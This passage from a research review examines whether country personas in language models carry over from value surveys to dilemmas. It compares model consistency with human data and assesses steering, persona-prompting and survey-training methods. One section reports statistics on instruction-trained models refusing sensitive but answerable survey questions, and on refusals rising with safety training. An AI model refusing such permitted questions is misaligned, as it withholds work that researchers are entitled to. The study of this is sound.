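Personas had their clearest effects where the prompt already stated the answer or something close to it. Only Dang and colleagues' short persona gave a model nothing but a country's name to work from, and it barely changed the answers to the dilemmas. But their models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and much larger models responded strongly to almost the same sentence in Tao and colleagues' survey. The persona may therefore have failed because the models were small rather than because the task changed. Running the 300 dilemmas on a current large model would be an inexpensive way to test this.

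## How consistent people are across the same kinds of task

A model that endorses loyalty in a questionnaire and then orders from the cheapest supplier may be doing what most people would do. We can't judge whether this inconsistency is a defect without knowing how consistent people are across the same tasks. Two of the studies of models also tested people.

### A questionnaire and 107 situations

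Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed most of the attention checks. Each person took both tests given to the models, answering the questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and about 107 of the Reddit situations, each of which had four possible responses.

The participants' two sets of results had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for the models. But the human figure seems to measure consistency in the group rather than in individuals, because Huang and colleagues appear to have averaged the participants' results for each value before correlating them. If half the participants cared most about tradition and always picked the traditional response, and the other half did the same with pleasure, everyone would be acting on their values. Yet both values would have middling averages in both tasks, and the correlation would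 depend mostly on the other eight values. Individuals' consistency could therefore be much higher or lower than 0.41.

As with the models' 0.32, ten values are too few for a precise estimate, so the difference between people and models means little.

On average, the participants made almost the same choices as the models, with a correlation of 0.99. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the responses were better advice regardless of a person's values. No two participants matched each other as closely as these averages did, and the correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

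Some of that variety is due to chance. Each person could choose a given value in only about 43 situations, so the rate at which they chose it could be off by as much as 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions.

### Survey answers and dilemmas in Vietnam

Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then gave each of them 30 of the study's dilemmas, three for every question. The table shows how strongly people's survey answers correlated with the number of matching dilemmas (0 to 3) in which they chose the corresponding side. Brackets mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

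| Survey question | Correlation with dilemma choices |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Qualities children should learn | 0.41 |
| Happiness | (0.20) |
| Signing petitions | (0.13) |
| National pride | (0.12) |
| Abortion | (0.07) |
| The country's goals | (−0.11) |
| Trust in other people | −0.30 |

Dang and colleagues count six of the ten questions as related to the dilemmas, including abortion, which was significant in a second test that modelled each choice separately. Five of the six were related in the expected direction. On the other, trust, people who said that most people can be trusted chose the trusting option less often, although this could be due to a reversed scale. The ten correlations average only 0.23.

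The sample was 65 people from one country, and Dang and colleagues don't report the respondents' ages or education. In a sample that small, a real correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected, so the bracketed figures don't show that those links are absent.

Even so, the table is a better standard for a persona than perfect agreement. If a persona raises a model's rating of the importance of God, the model's choices about religious holidays should probably change with that rating, as the Vietnamese respondents' choices did. There is less reason to expect such a link between views on the country's goals and choices in the related dilemmas, because those dilemmas are about a person's own life. Someone can want the government to put economic growth first and still choose a badly paid job for its freedom.

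### Attitudes, values and behaviour

People's attitudes often predict their behaviour only weakly. In a 1969 review, Allan Wicker concluded that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies and found a higher average correlation of 0.38, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variance in behaviour.

Kraus's correlation of 0.38 is close to Huang and colleagues' 0.41, but they measure different things. Correlations in attitude research usually measure whether people who favour something more than others do also act on it more. Huang and colleagues measured whether the values a group rates highest are also the ones it chooses most.

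How closely behaviour follows values also depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Pleasure, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to behaviour, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Social pressure may explain part of this pattern. Nearly everyone helps a friend move house, even people who put little weight on benevolence, but fewer feel obliged to observe a religious fast.

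If a persona makes a model rate benevolence higher but not act more kindly, the model would therefore resemble many people. A similar gap between how it rates tradition and how it acts would be less typical of people.

### Imagined and real shocks

Most of the models' "actions" are answers about imaginary situations, and people's answers to such questions can differ from what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse.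 The machine never delivered a shock.

Another 83 students only read a description of this scene and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said they would not, compared with 16% who declined in the real version.

Students' earlier approval ratings predicted whether they said they would press the button, but did not clearly predict whether they actually pressed it. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. The 1.35 was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no link. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict actual behaviour.

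That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Only about 31 students left the real button alone, so the estimate is rough. Their test statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, so the link may have been just as strong in the real dilemma. They also report a Bayesian analysis that favoured no link by 5.6 to 1, but they started by assuming that very large effects were plausible, which makes a small effect look more like no effect.

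In a later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or give it to a third person instead. This time, hypothetical answers did predict real choices, moderately according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help predict the second. The two findings are compatible because if 80% of people redirect the shock each time, regardless of what they did before, 32% will switch by chance.

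But many participants switched because they had just watched someone suffer and wanted to spread the pain fairly. Judged only by their two choices, they would look inconsistent, even though they were following a principle. A model that switches between separate conversations can't be compensating for its first decision, so chance or a change in the prompt is a more likely cause.

### How people respond to wording

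People also give different answers when the order of the questions or the answer scale changes. In a 1948 American survey by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 36% of respondents said they would let communist reporters into the country when that question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union.

On a scale from 0 to 1, answers to the reporters question shifted by 0.37, more than three times the typical difference of 0.114 between national averages in Khan and colleagues' data. Reversing the options often shifted models' answers by more than 0.114, so order affects both people and models. However, the reporters question became a textbook example because its effect was so large, and most changes of order have much smaller effects.

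The numbers on a scale can also affect people's answers. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves in the lower half, compared with only 13% on a scale from −5 to 5. A reasonable explanation is that people read 0 as little success and −5 as failure. The respondents were answering what they took to be different questions, so effects like this are not quite wording sensitivity.

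Huang and colleagues provide a closer comparison with the model tests. They repeated five situations for each participant with the options in a new order, and people chose the same response 69.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. In Jin and colleagues' paraphrased crash scenarios, the models were consistent 75.9% of the time, against 37.5% for coin tosses. To put both on one scale, divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

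people: (0.694 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.59

models: (0.759 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.61

The tasks differ too much for the near-tie to mean much, but single human answers are clearly not far steadier than single model answers. The setting can also affect human verdicts. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved a trolley problem to a more familiar context while keeping its structure, and an effect of the agent's role on people's judgements reversed.

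### A country's average and a person from the country

Most differences in values are between people in the same country. In a 2016 meta-analysis, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman put about 80% of the variation in cultural values within countries. The share may be even higher for single survey questions. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.34 within a country, as in the earlier example of a divided population, and national averages one of 0.114, then the share between countries is

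0.114² / (0.114² + 0.34²) = 0.10

Knowing someone's country therefore helps only a little in predicting their answer. If country accounts for 20% of the variance, the typical error falls by about 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89.

Suppose that 70% of people in one country would break a promise to keep a holy day, but 30% in another would. This is a large national difference, yet country accounts for only 16% of the variation in people's choices. Two people from the same country disagree 42% of the time, and two people from different countries disagree 58% of the time. The prompt "You are a person from the first country" therefore makes one choice more likely, but it doesn't determine what a particular person would choose.

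National averages are much steadier than the people behind them. With a standard deviation of 0.34 and a random sample of 1,000 respondents, the average has a standard error of

0.34 / √1,000 = 0.011

A second survey of the same population would give nearly the same result even if many respondents changed their answers for no good reason.

### Judging a persona as a person or as a country

"An average human being born in Thailand" could mean one ordinary Thai person or the Thai average, and each meaning requires a different standard of consistency.

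If the persona stands for one person, the human results are a reason to judge models leniently. A model whose survey answers and choices don't always match, or whose choices sometimes change when the options are shuffled, may be no more inconsistent than the people it imitates. Some of the evidence against models also lacks a human comparison. For example, Shen and colleagues had people check their items but not answer them, so nobody knows how often those people's stated values and actions would have disagreed.

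The leniency is harder to defend if the persona stands for a country. Averaging over many people removes much of their noise, but running a model many times doesn't remove a preference for the first option if every run shares it. People may also be inconsistent for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as social pressure or a wish to be fair after an earlier choice. Researchers can remove part of the shared error by averaging over both orders of the options, much as survey organisations shuffle the options between respondents. If a trivial rewording still changes the persona's average after that, the inconsistency of individual respondents doesn't excuse it.

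A one-sentence country persona should usually be judged by the national standard, because researchers score its answers against national averages. The model may also imagine different people in separate conversations, such as a devout grandmother for the survey and a secular student for the dilemma. Comparing their answers would not show whether either person is consistent, so only averages over many conversations can show transfer. Neither human sample can show which national averages should vary together, since each came from a single country.

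A detailed persona, such as Dang and colleagues' Aarav, is closer to an individual because the model receives the same description in every conversation. Aarav considers God very important, but he might still support replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Among the Vietnamese respondents, faith correlated strongly with such choices (0.65), but not strongly enough to rule out believers who would do the same.

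## Attempts to make a persona's values carry over by steering or training

The studies so far mostly observed what a persona does. Changing the model or its prompt can also help explain why a persona that works in a survey fails in another task. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows a country's survey answers but doesn't apply them elsewhere | Put survey answers in the prompt, or train the model on them | Its answers to new survey questions improve, but its choices and texts about the same values don't |
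| Safety training overrides the persona in some formats | Compare the same model before and after safety training | The persona effect transfers before the training but not after it |
| A habit of picking a particular option letter hides the persona effect | Ask every question in both orders and average the results | An effect that is invisible in one order appears in the average |
| The model stores values in linked form, or differently for each setting | Push one value in one direction | Other values move too, or the same push has different effects at home and at work |

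More than one explanation could be true. There may also be nothing to explain, if people's survey answers don't predict their choices in the other task either.

### Steering choices in dilemmas

Dang and colleagues used activation steering to test the fourth explanation on the three small models that had answered their dilemmas. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model runs.

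To build the vector, they wrote out 300 training dilemmas twice, once followed by the secular or self-expression option and once by the traditional or survival option. They recorded a layer's activations for both versions and averaged the differences:

v = average of (activations with the first option − activations with the second)

When the model answered a new dilemma, they changed the layer's activations h to

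h + α × v

where α sets the strength of the push. They did this at four layers, chosen because a small push there changed the choices most. None of the texts used to build the vector named a country.

For each model and country, Dang and colleagues searched for the steering strength α that brought the model's choices on some of the training dilemmas closest to the country's real position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A good result therefore shows that steering can move a model's choices, but not that the model contains any information about a country such as Mexico.

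The table gives the distance from the real position in 300 new dilemmas, averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

| Model | No persona | Detailed persona | Detailed persona and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.19 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.11 | 2.70 | 0.50 |

Steering made the largest difference for Qwen, which had hardly responded to its Mexican and Vietnamese personas. For Gemma, it made the results worse for two of the four countries. With the Vietnamese persona and no steering, Gemma was 1.18 from its target, and steering increased this to 1.67. The search for the steering strength α could have chosen no steering, so the chosen strength must have done at least as well as no steering on the training dilemmas, but it did worse on new dilemmas of the same kind.

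By the formula, a positive α should push choices towards the secular and self-expressive options, and so away from India, Mexico and Vietnam. But a positive α brought Qwen much closer to those countries. A sign was probably reversed in the calculation or the description.

Steering made Gemma less accurate on a standard test of general knowledge. On 1,000 questions, the detailed persona alone lowered accuracy from 0.608 to 0.562, and adding steering lowered it further to 0.536.

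### Linked values and different settings

If a model stored the map's two axes separately, a push along one would leave the other unchanged. Dang and colleagues measured the side effect with an entanglement ratio:

E = movement on the unintended axis / movement on the intended axis

E is 0 if only the intended axis moves and 1 if both axes move equally far. With steering alone, E was between 0.72 and 0.81.

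| Setting of the dilemma | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Legal | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Work | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The two axes are also correlated in human data, at 0.474 across countries in the WVS. If both axes have the same spread, a country one unit further along one axis is on average 0.47 units further along the other. The steered models moved by more than that, so the axes seem to be more tightly linked in the models than across countries. The comparison is rough because E ignores the direction of the side effect, so a model could score 0.8 by moving against the human pattern.

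Some of the linkage between the two axes may come from how they are measured. Dang and colleagues placed the models on the map with the same kind of factor analysis they applied to the human averages. In such an analysis, each of the ten answers usually contributes at least a little to both coordinates, so changing only the answers that define one axis would still move the other slightly.

The same steering also had different effects in different settings. When Dang and colleagues steered only the survival to self-expression axis, Qwen moved 0.15 units towards self-expression in work dilemmas and 0.22 towards survival in legal ones. These shifts nearly cancel, so averaging over settings would make steering appear to have no effect. Gemma moved 2.3 units on the other axis in legal dilemmas, while Llama moved by similar amounts in all three settings.

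This gives some support to the fourth explanation. A persona might seem inconsistent between a survey and a dilemma because the dilemma is set at work and the survey question isn't. But the dilemmas themselves differ too. Dang and colleagues point out that the law or company policy often limits what someone can choose, whatever their values.

The steering experiments covered only dilemmas and the general-knowledge test. To test transfer, a researcher could find the steering strength α that makes a model's survey answers match Mexico's, then use the same α for dilemmas and written advice.

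### Letter habits and refusals

A strong preference for one option letter can completely hide a persona effect. Let t be how strongly a model favours the traditional option, and h its habit of favouring B. The score for B minus the score for A is t + h when the traditional option is B, and −t + h when it is A. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives t without h.

Suppose h is 3 and a persona changes t from −0.5 to 0.5. The model's scores for B are 2.5 and 3.5 without the persona and 3.5 and 2.5 with it. It picks B all four times, so its printed answers don't show that the persona reversed its leaning. Dao-Sy and colleagues applied this correction to every crash dilemma in the MultiTP test. Comparing persona effects with and without the correction would show how much of the failure to transfer comes from letter habits.

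The most direct evidence on safety training comes from refusals. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concerned topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of these sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Models refused sensitive questions more often when told to imagine being a person from the country.

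When a model refused to answer, the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. On the sensitive questions, answers inferred this way scored 0.718 for closeness to the human average, compared with 0.690 for the answers models actually gave. The difference is small, and the two scores come from different sets of questions. If models refuse mainly where a country's people largely agree, the refused questions may have been easier to predict.

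OLMo 32B's training history is more persuasive. Over three successive stages, its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Zahraei and colleagues also found that changing a model's activations could turn refusals on or off.

Refusals can explain only part of the problem. On 9 of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and was also the most accurate model on the sensitive ones, so refusals may explain less of the problem in newer models. All the questions came from surveys, so the study can't show whether safety training makes a persona behave differently in a dilemma or an essay.

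### Survey answers in the prompt

Two methods from May 2026 give a model survey information without retraining it. The first, from Abels and colleagues' *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, uses personas that are each based on one WVS respondent. Models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT 5.4 and Gemini families answered other WVS questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results for each country.

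The value personas' gains over a country's name or a demographic description were largest for countries such as Ghana, and adding a nationality to the personas changed little. The models must therefore have inferred some attitudes from others, such as views on politics from views on authority, instead of only recalling national statistics.

The models' answers still varied less than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the probability p of each answer r:

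new p ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

Raising T spreads the probability over more answers, which also shifts the average. They chose β to restore the original average, and set T using human answers to the other test questions. The method brings the spread closer to that of human answers but can't correct a wrong average. They tested it only on the WVS and acknowledge that it might not work for open-ended answers or behaviour.

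Dao-Sy and colleagues tried survey-based personas on dilemmas, where a written summary of a country's WVS values had barely changed Phi-4's choices. For each country, they used WVS data to write four personas in the local language: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and a national average. Their method, DISCA, then works in four steps:

1. The model scores both options in a crash dilemma as each persona and without one.
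2. The method averages the personas' scores.
3. It searches for a small adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of it if two separate searches disagree.
4. It blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

The researchers chose the method's settings using three models and five countries, then tested it on seven models and 20 countries. The method reduced the distance from human preferences by 10% to 24% on six models and by 3% on the smallest. Phi-4 improved most, with its distance falling from 0.454 to 0.346.

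Most of this gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average, which pools all six kinds of choice, such as people against pets and high against low status. By the last of the 310 dilemmas, the running average had a weight of 0.93 and the current dilemma had a weight of 0.07. The disagreement between personas that gives the method its name contributed little, and removing the adjustment in the third step slightly improved the average result on all seven models.

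Such pooling makes a model less decisive, which improves its score on MultiTP's measure even when its priorities are wrong. After the correction, Llama 3.3 70B's distance from people's preferences fell by 21%, but its six preferences still had no correlation with theirs (−0.01).

The most revealing test gave the method the wrong country's personas. On Qwen2.5 7B, this increased the distance by only 0.001 to 0.003, compared with a total gain of 0.067, so another country's personas would have produced nearly all the improvement. On the 14B version, it increased the distance by about 0.02, more than the total gain of 0.008, but only the most distant country's personas had a clear effect. Country-specific survey information therefore did little to improve the 7B model's responses to dilemmas, but may have helped the 14B model more.

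Unlike the other methods described here, DISCA was also tried on several other kinds of task. On NormAd, a test of whether behaviour in a short story fits local norms, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6%, but averaging the personas did equally well. It brought answers to opinion surveys closer to national responses. On two other tests of cultural values, it did worse than either naming the country or averaging the personas.

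Its free-text test measured national details, not values. Given prompts that didn't name a country, Qwen2.5 7B wrote five short passages for each, and the method chose one. The chosen passages contained 47 references typical of the target country, compared with 8 without the personas. The personas were the only clue to the country, so some increase was almost certain. When the prompt named the country, the number fell.

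### Training on survey answers

Training can change a model more thoroughly than a prompt can. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used WVS answers to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of ten cultures. They then tested whether the models could recognise texts considered offensive in each culture. For comparison, the models without adapters received a prompt saying that they were chatbots from the relevant country.

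Survey training raised the base version of Llama 3.1 8B's score from 23.8 to 27.2 but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 30.0 to 28.0. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers after training, and the instruction-tuned version's rate fell from 21% to 11%. Its score fell anyway, so its valid answers probably became less accurate. The base version's gain may come from following the answer format better rather than from better knowledge of cultural values.

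The researchers also tested each adapter on the other cultures' texts. For each of the ten cultures, they divided the score of that culture's own adapter by the highest score any adapter got on the same texts, then averaged the results. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter has the highest score, 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. They interpret a low average as a sign that the adapters have lost distinctions between the cultures.

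They then added Wikipedia articles, stories from NormAd, or both to the training data. The table gives this distinctiveness score, followed by the score for recognising offensive texts.

| Instruction-tuned model | WVS only | WVS and Wikipedia | WVS and NormAd | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.76 / 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.73 / 37.9 |
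| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 / 48.1 | 0.90 / 46.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

(The paper gives Llama's score after WVS training as 28.0 in one place and 29.6 in another.)

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that cultural narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. But only the combination of WVS and NormAd did so for all three models, and using all the data together made the adapters less distinct for two of the models. The measure of distinctness is also unsuitable, because ten identical adapters would tie for best on every test and receive a perfect score of 1. Qwen's high scores may therefore mean that its adapters hardly differ.

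Llama's large gain in recognising offensive texts is better evidence that narratives help, but Gemma gained less than one point and Qwen's score fell slightly. NormAd's stories may have helped Llama because judging whether behaviour is acceptable resembles judging whether a text is offensive. Nobody has shown how closely WVS answers predict what people find offensive, so training on survey answers might fail on this task even if the model had learned the values perfectly.

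### What survey training removes

A model can become more accurate on surveys while giving less varied answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 WVS questions and tested them on six others in 12 countries. Each persona was a description of a real respondent in about 60 words, including their position on the map's two axes. For each country and question, Ziaei calculated

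spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Survey training raised the accuracy of the most accurate model, Tulu 3 70B, from 49.7% to 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for always giving each question's most common answer. Its average spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries but 0.11 for Nigeria.

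Much of the spread had disappeared earlier. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training. The ratio was 1.22 for the original model and 0.59 after the first stage of instruction training. The original model had the same spread for Western and other countries, but after that stage the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others. A large spread can be noise, but the original model's distribution of answers was also the closest to the human one of any model tested. This fits the idea that later training weakens a persona, although the loss began with general instruction training, before training on human preferences.

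Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives the most likely answer for each persona. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible predictor would have a ratio of about 0.31, and the ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower than this. Making the survey-trained models choose their words more randomly didn't restore the spread.

These ratios measure differences within countries, and a country's average can stay accurate even if every simulated person gives that average as their answer. Differences between countries were lost most clearly on the question of whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The survey-trained model and GPT-4o both answered 1 ("never") for all 1,544 respondents, while the real averages on the ten-point scale included 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o for the distribution of answers and sampled from it, the spread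 of answers returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

GPT-4o therefore had information that some respondents would give other answers but didn't use it when answering as one of them. That fits the first explanation, but a simpler one is that 1 was the most common answer overall, so a model maximizing its accuracy would choose it for nearly everyone.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between accuracy and diversity after training on WVS answers and testing on held-out ones. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce how WVS answers change with one attribute of a persona, such as education. They tested most countries on a different survey, and the average alignment score rose from 81.3 to 85.9 out of 100. The training therefore carried over to another survey, but this result covers only survey questions.

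### The tasks each method was tried on

| Method | Built or tuned on | Main test | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Dang and colleagues) | 300 dilemmas and the countries' map positions | 300 other dilemmas | General knowledge |
| Value personas (Abels and colleagues) | Ten WVS questions | Other WVS questions | None |
| DISCA (Dao-Sy and colleagues) | WVS data; settings chosen on three models and five countries | Crash dilemmas in 20 countries | Social norms, opinion surveys, national details in free text |
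| Adapters (Adilazuarda and colleagues) | WVS answers, with or without narratives | Recognising offensive texts | General knowledge |
| Survey training (Ziaei) | 15 WVS questions | Six other WVS questions | None |
| ACE-Align (Luo and colleagues) | WVS answers | Another survey, or held-out WVS questions | None |

Khan and colleagues also optimised their prompt on one set of survey questions and tested it only on another. Ng and Kasneci's contrasting examples described the same tendencies that they later scored. None of these studies trained a model on survey answers and then checked what position it took on those values in an essay, or how it used money or tools.

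*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes training models on simulated conversations between role-playing models. The training improved the cultural alignment of several models' values, so social behaviour may be a useful source of training data for values.

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the need for values to carry over between tasks by generating cultural training data in the format of each task. They argue that aligning a model's broad values doesn't prepare it for specific tasks. A separate component selects the adapter for the right culture. They report consistent improvements over prompting and other training methods across ten national cultures, but their approach requires new training data for each new kind of task.
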